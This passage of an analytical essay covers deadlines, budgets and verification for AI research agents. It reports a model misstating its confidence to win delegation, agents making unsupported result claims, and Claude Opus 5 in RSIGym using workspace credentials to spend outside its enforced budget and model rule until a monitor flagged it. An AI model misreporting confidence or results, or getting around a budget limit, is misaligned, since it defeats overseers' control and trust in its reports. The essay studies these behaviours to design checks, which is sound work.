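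The principal could ask the agent for its estimated chance of success, instead of counting milestones, and let the run continue while the estimate stays high enough. She could also have the agent trained to give accurate probabilities. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for stating one's true estimate. Under one such rule, the Brier score, misstating the estimate by d worsens the agent's average score by d² compared with reporting it truthfully.

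Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that this stops working once approval depends on the answer and the agent's reward depends on approval. The agent then does best by exaggerating whenever approval is worth more to it than the score it loses. Under a stopping rule, that loss can be tiny. Suppose the principal continues while the stated probability is at least 1/12, her own cutoff. An agent whose true estimate has fallen to 1/34 has to add only 5.4 percentage points, which lowers its expected score by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

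This result holds even if the agent is rewarded only in training and not paid during a run, so it applies more directly to language models than Li's contract does. Lovén and colleagues identify two solutions: commitment by the principal, and role separation, so that whoever states the confidence does not also gain from the approval.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) measured how a language model behaves under such incentives. In the game, an agent states its confidence before each task, and a user then decides whether to delegate the task. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, and she sees whether it succeeded only if she delegates. In the two-round version, consistently honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, because a user who believed every report would attribute a failure to bad luck, and the agent could falsely claim confidence without penalty.

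The researchers told the model its true chance of success on each task, so any misstatement was a response to the game, not a misjudgement. The model stated high confidence on 98 percent of the tasks it was likely to complete, but also on 56 percent of those it would probably fail. By Bayes' rule, a confident report should multiply a listener's odds by less than 1.8. Even the noisy milestones in the example multiply them by four.

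On real mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Outside the game, it stated an average confidence of 82 percent and got 73 percent of the answers right. The game doubled the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. It also made the reports less informative, as the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

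A laboratory would not normally tell its research agent to maximise fees, so these figures are a poor guide to how much a real agent exaggerates. They do show that training a model to estimate its chances well is not enough to make it report them accurately, since the model in the first experiment was given exact probabilities and still misreported them.

### Checking results outside the agent's reach

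The most direct remedy is to check results without relying on the agent's account. In the EviBound test, a program looked for each claimed result in the experiment-tracking records. That check alone reduced the share of unsupported claims from 100 to 25 percent, and adding an approval step reduced it to zero.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested several ways of checking a paper's numbers against the agent's files. The simplest, looking for the number anywhere in the files, catches almost nothing because a misplaced number is in the files by definition. Their own program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels next to the matching entry. It then repeats the search with slightly altered numbers to check that the match is better than chance. As an alternative, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best-matching entries for each number and asked whether the entries supported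 it.

The table applies their acceptance rates to the bad project in the example. The project reaches 0.05 genuine milestones a day, and the agent reports another 0.1 a day without support. The principal counts only milestones that pass the check, and she lowers both of her assumed milestone rates because the check rejects some genuine ones.

| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Milestones counted per day in the bad project | Rate above which the deadline recedes |
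|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.150 | 0.108 |
| Number appears in the files | 100% | 94% | 0.144 | 0.108 |
| Language model compares the entries | 95% | 36% | 0.083 | 0.103 |
| Program matches number and context | 49% | 13% | 0.038 | 0.053 |

Both the language model and the matching program bring the counted rate below the critical one, so the deadline works again. Neither has to be perfect for this. The program is safer, but it rejects half of the genuine milestones, so the principal waits longer for evidence in favour of a good project. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted on claims Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, 51 were right.

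Most of the numbers that the program failed to certify turned out to have a proper source, so a principal who treated each failure as proof of misconduct would accuse honest agents more often than dishonest ones. She can instead withhold the extension until someone has looked at the claim.

These checks still depend on files that the agent wrote. A number can match its source and still come from a flawed experiment or from the luckiest of ten runs. The principal can guard against luck by rerunning the method herself with fresh random seeds. With three attempts a day, the agent could report a pass for the useless method on 14 percent of days, but a single rerun by the principal would confirm only one in twenty of those passes, or 0.7 percent of days.

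Suppose that a sound method passes each test 20 percent of the time. The agent would report a pass on 49 percent of days, and the principal would confirm one on about 10 percent. A confirmed pass is therefore about fourteen times as common with a sound method as with a useless one, compared with four times for a single test reported honestly. However, one rerun also rejects four out of five claims about the sound method. Several reruns would reject fewer but use more resources.

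Repeating a test that has a loophole doesn't help, because the same shortcut will work again. The principal needs test data that the agent hasn't seen and evaluation code that it can't edit. Even then, she learns only whether the method works, not whether it is new. In InnovationEval, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding the human researchers' technique. That technique had probably been in its training data, but the model's report didn't mention the source.

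Guo assumes that both sides can recognise a success, which is nearly true in some fields. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal mathematics, where a proof assistant checks every step, so the agent's opinion of its own proof is irrelevant. Most machine-learning research has nothing comparable. The paper examined the public releases of 24 research systems and found that 83 percent included code, but only 38 percent included the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. A laboratory that owns the machines can keep those records itself.

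### Evidence that allows for the agent's choice of when to stop

An agent that decides when to stop an experiment can create a false impression of success even without falsifying any data. An ordinary significance test with a 5 percent error rate has that rate if the agent checks the result once, on a date fixed in advance. If the agent checks every day and stops at the first favourable result, a false success is much more likely.

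*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses a measure of evidence that avoids this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the project is bad. An e-process is a running score that remains an e-value whenever anyone decides to stop, even if they base that decision on the results so far. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a bad project's score ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a, so a bad project is unlikely to reach a high score by luck.

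The principal in the example already has such a score. It starts at 1, quadruples at each milestone, and shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.15) each day. The score is the factor by which the evidence has changed her odds, and in a bad project with honest milestones its average stays at 1. The chance that such a project ever raises her odds twentyfold is therefore at most one in twenty, however the agent times its exit.

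Chugg and colleagues design contracts in which a company pays a fee to enter a trial and receives a payment each time the evidence first reaches a set level. A company with an ineffective treatment cannot expect to profit if the payments, each divided by its evidence level, add up to no more than the fee. This deterrent depends on the fee, so it doesn't work on an AI agent, which has nothing to pay with.

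The arithmetic still works if the principal grants computing time instead of money. Suppose she grants 8 extra days when the score first reaches 4 and another 32 when it first reaches 16. A bad project has at most a one in four chance of the first grant and a one in sixteen chance of the second, so on average she wastes at most four extra days on it. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's goals or bias.

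The score is reliable only if the data are real and complete. If the agent pads a bad project's milestones to 0.15 a day, the average score reaches about 20 after ten days instead of staying at 1. Leaving out failed runs distorts the score in a similar way, because the score has to include them.

The principal can correct for selective reporting if she knows how many runs there were. If the agent made ten attempts and reports only the best e-value, she can divide it by ten. The result is a valid e-value because it can't exceed the average of all ten, which is itself a valid e-value. The same correction works when the attempts come from several copies of an agent. But she has to take the number of runs from the computing system's job records, since an agent that leaves out nine runs may also leave them out of its count.

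## Can the principal keep to a deadline?

In the example, the principal hardly needs to bind herself. Guo's rule is time-consistent, so she still wants to stop when the deadline arrives.

That result relies on the assumption that only the evidence about the project changes from day to day. Each day of work costs 1 unit, a good project has the same chance of succeeding each day, and stopping never leaves an experiment half finished. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the principal may want to grant an extension when the deadline comes, even one she would have ruled out at the start.

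### Work worth finishing but not worth starting

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, describe a bank that cannot tell quick projects from slow ones when it lends. A quick project needs one unit of capital and a slow one needs two. Suppose a slow project returns 1.5 units on completion. The bank would not knowingly fund one, because it would lose 0.5. But it learns that the project is slow only after spending the first unit. If it stops then, it loses 1, but if it lends a second unit, it loses only 0.5, so it lends again. Entrepreneurs with slow projects foresee this and apply for loans, although they would stay away if they expected the bank to cut them off.

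Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term from János Kornai's work on socialist firms whose losses the state always covered. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, defines it as a funder's inability to hold an enterprise to a fixed budget, so that the enterprise ends up with more money than the funder would have thought efficient at the start.

A research agent can put its principal in the same position. Suppose that on day 25.4 the agent starts a six-day experiment whose result would be worth 3 units to her. She would have refused, because she loses 1 unit for each day the experiment runs. By the deadline, four days have passed, and she gains by extending the run because she would lose only 2 more units to get a result worth 3. The agent gets extra time without misreporting anything.

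Maskin also reviews a model in which a monopolist passes up a free investment that would have made it profitable, because it expects the government to subsidise it rather than lose its output. Similarly, an agent that leaves all its writing until the last day can pressure its principal to extend the deadline, because she would otherwise lose the write-up. She can protect herself by refusing to start any job that cannot finish before the deadline, though some computing time may then go unused in the last few days.

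### When prices or models change during a run

Suppose the price of computing halves just before the deadline. A day of work now uses money that would have earned 0.5 units elsewhere, while a good project still earns the principal 2 units a day. Her benefit-cost ratio rises from 1 to 3, and the agent's rises from 3 to 7. Her cutoff falls from 1/12 to 1/34. Recalculating the deadline with these ratios moves it from 29.4 days to 43.4, so she now wants to grant two more weeks.

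A better model has a smaller effect on the deadline if it is better at everything. Suppose a new model doubles both the success rate of a good project and the value of the safe alternative. The benefit-cost ratios stay the same, but the principal's cutoff falls to 1/22 because a good project would now succeed sooner. The deadline moves 3.2 days later, assuming the old model's failures count fully as evidence against the project. If the old model was too weak to succeed even with a sound idea, its failures are weaker evidence and the extension should be longer.

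Extending the run is the right decision in both cases, and the principal can write such changes into the rule beforehand, for example by setting a separate deadline for each price. But she has to judge a change she did not foresee when it happens, and the agent can argue that it justifies more time.

### A plan for one more day

The agent can also ask for more time when nothing outside the run has changed. Writing a plausible plan takes it almost no effort, and refusing seems petty. At the deadline, the expected gain from another day almost equals its cost, so granting one day loses the principal only about 0.04 units on average. Granting ten would lose her about 3.2 units. Kirgis and colleagues granted a 24-hour extension in a similar position.

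A principal who updated her beliefs correctly would find each further day harder to justify than the last. A persuasive plan from the agent can prevent this. If it raises her estimate from 1/12 to 1/6, another 7.9 days will look worthwhile, and an equally persuasive plan at the end of that time will get the agent another 7.9. But the mere existence of a plan is no evidence about the agent's prior, because any agent still working would accept more time.

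Some plans do deserve more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can invent new approaches at a cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver doesn't know whether the problem itself is easy or hard. The best strategy sometimes returns to an abandoned approach, which it would never do if the difficulty were known. As other approaches fail too, the solver attributes more of the failure to the problem's difficulty, and the first approach looks more promising again. A plan to return to an old method may therefore be sound rather than a way of stalling.

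The principal has to judge the plan by its content, which is harder than enforcing a deadline. She can have the agent list its fallback approaches at launch, before it needs a reason to continue, and then set a deadline that allows time for them.

### When a commitment is worth having

A deadline can do harm if the principal hasn't decided what will happen when it arrives. Honryo (2026), in *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, studies a regulator who reviews a firm's product. The firm either has good reason to think the product works or knows that it doesn't. Decisive evidence arrives at a random time if the product works and never arrives otherwise. Both sides pay for the review as long as it lasts, and the regulator may approve the product without evidence.

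Without commitment, the principal sometimes does so, just often enough that a firm with a useless product is indifferent between staying and withdrawing. Many of these firms withdraw at the start, and others drop out later. The principal still loses confidence in the remaining products while no evidence arrives, and she rejects them when her confidence reaches one half.

Suppose that 40 percent of products work, that a promising firm is 95 percent sure its product works, and that evidence for a working product takes a month on average to arrive. The regulator gains 1 from approving a working product and loses 1 from approving a useless one. Each month of review lowers her payoff by 0.1 and the firm's by 0.2. In her best equilibrium, the review lasts up to 2.9 months and is worth 0.330 to her. If she halves that limit without committing to anything else, the review's value to her falls to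 0.261. With the shorter review, 80 percent of the firms that know their product is useless withdraw at the start, down from 92 percent.

If she commits to a fixed deadline and promises never to approve without evidence, a firm with a useless product has no chance of approval, so it never applies. The best deadline is then 4.3 months, and the review is worth 0.346.

Committing to a deadline doesn't always help. Honryo proves that the committed deadline is better whenever the regulator loses at least as much from waiting as a promising firm does. If she loses less, the result depends on how quickly evidence arrives. The committed deadline is better if the monthly arrival rate is more than twice the promising firm's monthly loss from waiting, measured as a share of what approval is worth to the firm. It is worse if evidence arrives so slowly that even a promising firm won't apply without some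 chance of approval on trust. Between these cases, it is better if promising firms are sure enough of their products.

In the numerical example, the regulator can easily reject a product at the committed deadline, because her confidence has already fallen below one half. It is harder for her to keep her promise to withhold approval before the deadline.

This benefit depends on the applicant's costs of continuing. An AI agent bears none, so the same promise would not drive it away from a hopeless project. The warning about short deadlines is still relevant to laboratories that accept or reject an agent's results at the end of a run. Honryo cites studies of American drug reviews by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, which found that approvals pile up just before official deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. A reviewer who must decide by a set date may lower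 the standard.

Commitment also helps when the parties disagree about how to work. In the second part of Wu's paper, an investor and an entrepreneur both want a breakthrough as soon as possible. The entrepreneur bears the cost of inventing new approaches, so he tries too few and spends too long on each. The investor can influence him only through the share of the breakthrough's value she offers him.

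When the difficulty is known and the investor cannot commit, in one equilibrium she offers the same share at every moment. With commitment, the best contract among those Wu considers starts with a larger share and reduces it over time. The entrepreneur then tries more approaches early, and these keep improving the chance of success later, but he explores less in the long run than he would without the commitment. If success still hasn't come, the investor would like to raise the share again, but the entrepreneur would have less reason to hurry if he expected her to.

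But when the difficulty is uncertain, failures make both the investor and the agent more pessimistic, so the investor may want to promise a larger share for late success to keep the agent exploring. The share in the best contract can therefore fall, rise and fall again over time. Wu doesn't analyse contracts with a deadline, so the result doesn't show that a deadline would create the same useful pressure.

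An AI agent has no share to lose, but it can search too narrowly. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents did so when it cut its exploration short. A deadline limits how long such an agent works but does not broaden its search.

### Budgets that software enforces

A laboratory can enforce a spending limit on an AI agent more precisely than on a team of people. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a research environment in which agents try to improve a smaller language model, usually with a budget of $500 per run. The agent buys training, model calls and evaluations from online services, and can check its balance at any time. Before acting on a request, each service checks the remaining budget with a separate authorisation service. Once the money is gone, the services refuse further paid work and the platform halts any training job in progress.

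Such a limit covers only the spending that passes through it. Meng and colleagues billed the agent's reasoning separately and left the credentials for that account in the agent's workspace. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found the credentials and tested whether using them changed its balance. It then used them to make 15 successful requests to other models, outside the budget. The requests cost about six cents, but they also got around a rule about which model it could use to generate training data. A second agent monitoring the run reported the requests, and the researchers stopped the run.

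The published runs provide little evidence about how agents behave when the money runs out. The six agents in the main experiment spent between 6 and 83 percent of their total allocations, and none of the four runs with a doubled budget used it up.

The principal can stop an agent, but she has not committed to keeping it stopped, and the software doesn't prevent her from changing her mind either. The experimenters choose the budget, and Meng and colleagues doubled it for those four runs. Stopping an agent is also easy to undo. When a company closes a laboratory, the staff find other jobs, and the cost of replacing them discourages the company from reopening it. An AI agent's files and notes remain, so a new run can read them and continue the work.

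Dewatripont and Maskin suggest dividing the money between banks to make the promise believable. If the first bank has only one unit of capital, an entrepreneur with a slow project has to ask a second bank for the other. The second bank must receive part of the return and can't see how well the first one supervised the project. Since the first bank keeps less of the return, it supervises less, and the value of the finished project falls, say from 1.5 units to 0.9. The second unit of capital is no longer worth lending, so neither bank rescues the project.

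A laboratory could likewise fund extensions from a separate budget, but requiring a second person's approval isn't enough to enforce the deadline. Anyone who weighs the full 3 units from the half-finished experiment against the 2 units needed to complete it will approve the extension, whichever budget funds it. A separate budget works only if its holder gains less from finishing than the laboratory as a whole does. For the same reason, it also blocks good projects whose benefits come slowly, a drawback that Dewatripont and Maskin emphasise.

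### Limits and promises

A plain limit works whether or not the agent expects an extension. In the example, an agent with a low prior quits at its own cutoff either way, and the others stop when the computing stops. If the principal keeps to day 29.4, she earns 36.5 percent more than the safe alternative, even from agents that were sure she would extend the deadline. An agent's expectations matter only if they change how it works before the deadline, for example by encouraging it to leave experiments unfinished.

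Rules that reward honest reports are more fragile. In Escobar and Zhang's model, for example, a delay before investing deters false good news only if the agent believes the principal will wait, but once an honest report shows the principal that the project is good, she wants to invest at once.

In the contracts of Chugg and colleagues, the principal announces when the trial will end, perhaps because her budget will run out, and what she will pay for strong evidence. The company pays its entry fee first, so it will take part only if it trusts her to pay the rewards. It doesn't have to trust her about the end date, because she can end the trial herself.

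Privately intending to keep a promise doesn't help if the agent can't see how firmly the principal is bound. Hongcheng Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, illustrates this with a borrower who promises interest to an investor. If she defaults, a court hands her assets to the investor. If everyone knows her assets are worth 0.75, she can credibly promise 50 percent interest and gains 0.25 from the deal. If everyone knows they are worth 0.24, she can credibly promise only 20 percent and gains 0.16. If the investor can't see the assets and thinks they may be worth as little as 0.24, the borrower gains only 0.16 whichever amount she has. A borrower with few assets would copy any more generous promise that investors believed, and then default.

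The result holds under a standard restriction on what the investor may infer from an unexpected offer. It implies that a measure helps only if it improves the worst case. An agent in RSIGym can see its balance, but not whether the experimenters will raise it later. Telling the agent in the prompt that the deadline is final doesn't resolve this uncertainty, since a principal who intended to extend the deadline could write the same thing.

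Li's model covers a single deal. A laboratory that launches thousands of runs might earn a reputation for refusing extensions. Maskin notes that a bank with a reputation for toughness might deter slow projects, and that models of soft budgets exclude this possibility by assumption. But an agent with no memory of earlier runs can't learn about the laboratory's reputation from experience. The laboratory would have to give the agent records of those runs, and the agent would need a reason to trust them.

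### Persuading the agent to stop

A principal that can't commit to a deadline can partly make up for this through the information it gives the agent. In Chen and Liu's model, the agent decides when to stop, but only the principal knows how much a success would be worth to the agent. With an AI agent, the principal might know whether the result would still serve the goal in the agent's instructions now that another group has published something similar.

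Suppose the project has a prior of 0.5, so the principal wants to stop on day 24.0. The agent thinks its benefit-cost ratio is equally likely to be 5.5 or 0.5. The average is 3, so without further information the agent would work until day 35.0. The principal's best policy is to confirm a high ratio about four times out of five and otherwise say nothing. If she says nothing, the agent lowers its probability that the ratio is high from one half to one sixth and stops on day 26.9. If she confirms a high ratio, the agent works until day 41.0.

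Messaging the agent is a weak substitute for an enforceable deadline. It earns the principal 34.4 percent more than the safe alternative, compared with 34.2 percent if she says nothing and 35.8 percent if she can enforce a stop on day 24. The same message restrains the agent in one case and encourages it in the other.

Chen and Liu use "brake" for a message that shortens the work and "accelerator" for one that keeps a pessimistic agent going. With the accelerator, the principal promises to reveal any bad news on a set date before her preferred stopping time, so that hearing nothing on that date encourages the agent to continue. The best version requires her to commit in advance to what she will reveal, because when the date comes, she would rather reveal less and keep the agent working. Without commitment, the model has an equilibrium in which she reveals bad news gradually.

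The brake doesn't require the principal to commit to what her future messages will say, so she could use it even if she can't trust herself to refuse an extension. But the agent has to be able to rely on what she tells it. She can write anything in a prompt, so she needs evidence the agent can check, such as the rival group's published paper.

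## Is the agent's bias known and fixed?

The 29.4-day deadline depends on the agent's benefit-cost ratio, which is 3 in the example. Guo assumes this ratio is known, but no laboratory can look it up. A laboratory may not even know whether its AI research agent will work for too long or stop too soon.

### Agents that stopped with money left

Kirgis and colleagues provide the most detailed record of how AI agents use a large research budget. They posed two research problems. One was to find out whether changes to a language model's weights, the numbers set in training, can measure and control its personality traits. The other was to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both, running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a computer.

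The personality run used just over a third of its $3,000 in model credit and the detector run used about 40 percent, although the instructions for both encouraged spending the rest. In one run, the agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

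This looks like a bias towards stopping, and so does the way the agents treated their ideas. The detector agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours. Both agents rejected reasonable hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets that were too weak to settle anything.

But neither agent gave up on its paper and started again, even though the automatic self-review never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The detector agent decided that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining days supporting that claim. It dropped ideas too early but kept working on a failing paper for too long, so the direction of its bias depends on whether the principal treats the idea or the whole run as the project. The set-up may explain part of this persistence, since it required the agent to produce a paper.

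Unspent money doesn't prove that an agent is biased. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. If they are right, a principal who wanted value for money would also have stopped. She lost more when the agents hastily rejected ideas they had plenty of money to test properly.

The agent behaved differently when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of those two days moving between hypotheses and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol itself tends to use up its budget, because the program and the restart rule changed along with the model. In this run, the researchers' software restarted the agent whenever it stopped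 with budget left.

Even a single model's bias may not be fixed. In two pilot runs with its reasoning mode off, Opus 4.8 worked on the same questions but returned papers within a few days instead of working close to the deadline. A principal who measured its persistence in the pilots would have underestimated it for the main runs.

This evidence comes from five runs and two research questions. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that their software may have held the agents back. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the detector run and five in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. They doubt that this mattered much, because the two runs failed in the same ways despite the different number of restarts. They could not test Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

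### Agents that did not see failure coming

Lin and colleagues found the opposite problem. They gave five models four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, document-search questions, software repairs, and managing a simulated warehouse. Each model first worked without a budget constraint. The researchers then showed it the log of its own run, one turn at a time, and asked how much more it would need to finish. It could give a range or answer "impossible".

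In all 20 pairings of model and task, forecasts were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget had been used. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended at the first "impossible". The rule would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are large even though the alarms usually come late, because the rule acts on the first alarm and some runs produced one early, when most forecasts were still optimistic. Across the five models, 550 of the 1,094 failed runs produced an "impossible" and would have been stopped.

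Whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of a success. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, all runs cost the same, and the rule saves half the cost of the failed runs but loses three successes. The rule then saves the cost of 20 runs, so it is worth using if a success is worth less than the cost of about seven runs. A laboratory looking for a rare breakthrough might reasonably reject it.

The size of the error varied too. GPT-5.2 Instant gave false alarms in 6.6 percent of checks on successful runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged feasibility much better over a whole puzzle than on its first turn, while Qwen3-235B got worse as its software repairs went on. Most of these tasks are also far smaller than a research project. The puzzles, for example, had a cap of 2,500 tokens, which is a few pages of text.

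### Optimism and preference

The forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected had no effect on whether a run continued, so a model had nothing to gain by exaggerating. They are therefore evidence of what the models believed. The only bias in Guo's theory is a wish to continue, and the forecasts are not evidence of that.

In the simplest case, the difference doesn't affect the deadline. An agent might share the principal's benefit-cost ratio of 1 but overstate the odds of a good project by a factor of three. If the true prior is 0.5, this agent puts the probability at 0.75 and stops after 35.0 days without success, the same day as the biased agent. The two agents choose the same stopping date at every prior, so the best deadline is still 29.4 days.

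Whether the agent is optimistic or biased affects what the principal can do with its report. The optimistic agent reports its estimate sincerely, so the principal can divide the reported odds by three and apply her own stopping date. She then earns 37.8 percent more than the safe alternative, as much as if she could see the prior herself. The biased agent would respond to the same correction by exaggerating more.

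Optimism may also get worse during a run. Suppose an agent starts with the right prior but learns from failure at half the proper speed, so its odds take two weeks to halve instead of one. It works twice as long as the principal would like. The overrun is 2.0 days for a prior of 0.1 and 46.0 days for a prior of 0.9, whereas Guo's agent overruns by 11.0 days at every prior. The best deadline for the slow-learning agent is 27.2 days.

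Training can correct some of this bias. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the puzzles, its accuracy in judging whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. It was worse at estimating the remaining cost, and even after further training, fewer than half of the ranges it gave contained the true figure. Models trained on one task also kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on another, so a laboratory can't assume that an agent trained to recognise hopeless puzzles will recognise hopeless research projects.

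To tell optimism from preference, the principal could ask for forecasts that don't affect the run, as Lin and colleagues did, or look for signs of expected failure in the model's internal activations. If the agent privately expects to fail and continues anyway, optimism doesn't explain why.

### An agent that wants to stop too soon

If the agent's benefit-cost ratio is a third of the principal's instead of three times as high, its cutoff is 21.4 percent, while hers is 8.3 percent. With a prior of 0.5, it stops after 13.0 days, although she would like it to continue for 24.0. With a prior below its cutoff, it doesn't start.

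The principal needs to set this agent a minimum run, a period during which it may not give up. A deadline can't help, because the best one is too late ever to bind. The 29.4-day deadline would stop only agents with priors above about 0.84, and the principal wants all of those to work longer than they would choose to.

The calculation mirrors the one for the deadline. A minimum affects only the agents that would otherwise have stopped earlier, and the best single date for them is the one she would choose for their average prior. Let θ* be the prior of an agent that wants to stop exactly when the minimum ends. The priors it affects run from 0.1 to θ*, so the condition is

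θ*/(1−θ*) = 3 × (0.1 + θ*)/(1.9 − θ*).

The solution is θ* ≈ 0.636, which gives a minimum run of 18.6 days. With this minimum, the principal earns 36.4 percent more than from the safe alternative, compared with 34.4 percent more if the agent can choose when to stop.

The minimum run is harder for the principal to stick to than the deadline because it isn't time-consistent. If an agent quits on day 25, she can work out that its prior was about 0.77. She would want 36 days of work for that prior, so she is tempted to make the agent continue. An agent that expected this would quit earlier, to look like one with a worse project. To keep the agent's choice informative, she has to let it stop even when she knows it should continue.

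Software can easily enforce the minimum by restarting an agent that stops, but making the extra days useful is much harder. Suppose the agent works until its own preferred date and then repeats old experiments until day 18.6. The principal pays for those days and learns nothing from them, so her gain falls to 28.6 percent, which is less than if she had let the agent stop.

Kirgis and colleagues set their 48-hour exploration rule because agents in the pilot runs had committed to an approach too hastily, but the rule didn't produce a wider search. The personality agent had planned to compare three methods, but it saw some positive results from the first and ignored the other two. The restart rule for GPT-5.6 Sol made sure the money was spent, but the agent still ran experiments too small to support its conclusions.

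### Giving a reluctant agent a reason to continue

*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) shows how a regulator can keep a drug company from abandoning a clinical trial when she can't pay it to continue and controls only the standard for approval. In Guo's model, by contrast, the principal controls the experimentation throughout. McClellan's company bears more of the trial's cost than the regulator does and wants approval more. Both see the evidence as it comes in.

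When the company running a drug trial can quit, the regulator does better to lower her approval standard after bad results than to keep it fixed, as she would if she ran the trial herself. Suppose she approves at 95 percent confidence, but bad results have brought confidence down to 40 percent and the company is about to give up. If it leaves, she gets nothing. If she lowers the standard to 90 percent, the company continues, and a drug that reaches 90 percent is still worth approving. She can still require 95 percent in trials where the evidence never fell that far.

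McClellan proves that the best rule makes many small concessions of this kind. The standard stays fixed until the company is about to quit. Each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company in the trial, and she never raises it. At a set floor, she lets the company quit. As a result, drugs approved after long trials are more likely to be useless than drugs approved quickly.

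The company may also know more about the drug than the regulator does at the start. The regulator can offer a fast track, with a lower initial standard, to a company that says it is confident. If the evidence falls to a set level, the company loses the fast track and the standard jumps. A company that exaggerated its confidence has more reason to expect this than an honest one, so the fast track is less attractive to it.

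An AI agent can't leave if software keeps restarting it, but it can stop doing useful work, so the principal still has to give it a reason to try. Lowering the standard gives it one only if the agent behaves as though it wants its results accepted and expects more work to achieve that. Kirgis and colleagues' agents revised their papers after bad reviews, but mostly by narrowing the claims and adding caveats. With agents like these, a lower standard might just let weaker papers through. The fast track has a similar limit, because the threat of a stricter standard won't motivate an agent that only wants more computing time.

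### When stopping tells the principal nothing

Guo's deadline is later than day 24.0 because the agents with the worst projects quit first. This assumes that agents decide when to quit based on what they know about their projects. An AI agent may instead stop because it has lost track of the time, misread its budget or decided that the paper looks finished. The remaining agents' projects are then no better on average than those of the agents that quit.

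In that case the average prior stays at 0.5, and the best deadline falls from 29.4 to 24.0 days. If the principal kept the 29.4-day deadline with an agent that never stopped on its own, she would earn 35.3 percent more than the safe alternative instead of 35.8 percent.

The principal can lose much more by letting such an agent quit early. A run with an average prior that ends on day 5 for no good reason earns only 18.7 percent more than the safe alternative. If stopping is uninformative, the best minimum is also 24.0 days, so the principal can set a fixed end date and ignore the agent's choice. She can test whether stopping is informative by continuing a random sample of the runs that agents wanted to end. If those runs succeed as often as the others over the next few weeks, the agents' decisions contained no information.

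### What a wrong guess costs

The table shows the principal's average gain over the safe alternative, in percent, for five rules and five kinds of agent. It assumes that the agent does full work throughout the run. The last rule combines a minimum with a deadline, so the agent may stop at any time between day 18.6 and day 29.4.

| Rule | Agent's ratio 1/3 | Agent's ratio 1 | Agent's ratio 3 | Agent's ratio 10 | Agent never stops |
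|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses freely | 34.4 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| Every run stops on day 24.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Deadline on day 24.0 | 34.1 | 37.1 | 36.2 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Deadline on day 29.4 | 34.4 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Minimum of 18.6 days, deadline on day 29.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 35.3 |

Here the principal loses less by misjudging the size of the agent's bias than by misjudging its sign. A principal who sets the 29.4-day deadline for an agent with a ratio of 3 loses at most half a percentage point if the ratio turns out to be 1 or 10, or if the agent never stops. If the bias has the opposite sign, she earns 34.4 percent instead of the 36.4 percent she would have earned with the right minimum run.

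Adding the minimum helps protect her against that mistake. It lowers the gain by 0.2 points if the ratio is 3, as she assumed, and raises it by almost two points if the ratio is 1/3. This protection disappears if the agent fills the forced days with useless work, because the gain for a ratio of 1/3 would then fall back to 28.6 percent. She should therefore check that the extra days produce new experiments before she relies on a minimum.

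These losses are small partly because the example includes no very damaging mistakes. In the top row, an agent that never stops eliminates the whole gain, so setting some limit on the run matters far more than choosing the right one.

### Rules for a principal who doesn't know the bias

Delegation theorists have begun to study principals who know less, but most of the recent work limits what the principal knows about the circumstances, not about the agent. In the main model of He and colleagues, the principal knows her manager's bias exactly. In an extension, she knows only an upper limit on the bias, and the bias may vary with market conditions in any way. The rule designed for the largest possible bias still gives the best worst-case guarantee.

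The same advice works in the example, although their manager makes only a single choice. If the principal knows that the agent's ratio lies between 1 and 10, she can plan for 10 and set the deadline on day 24.0. This guarantees that she earns at least 35.8 percent more than the safe alternative, compared with 35.4 percent for the 29.4-day deadline.

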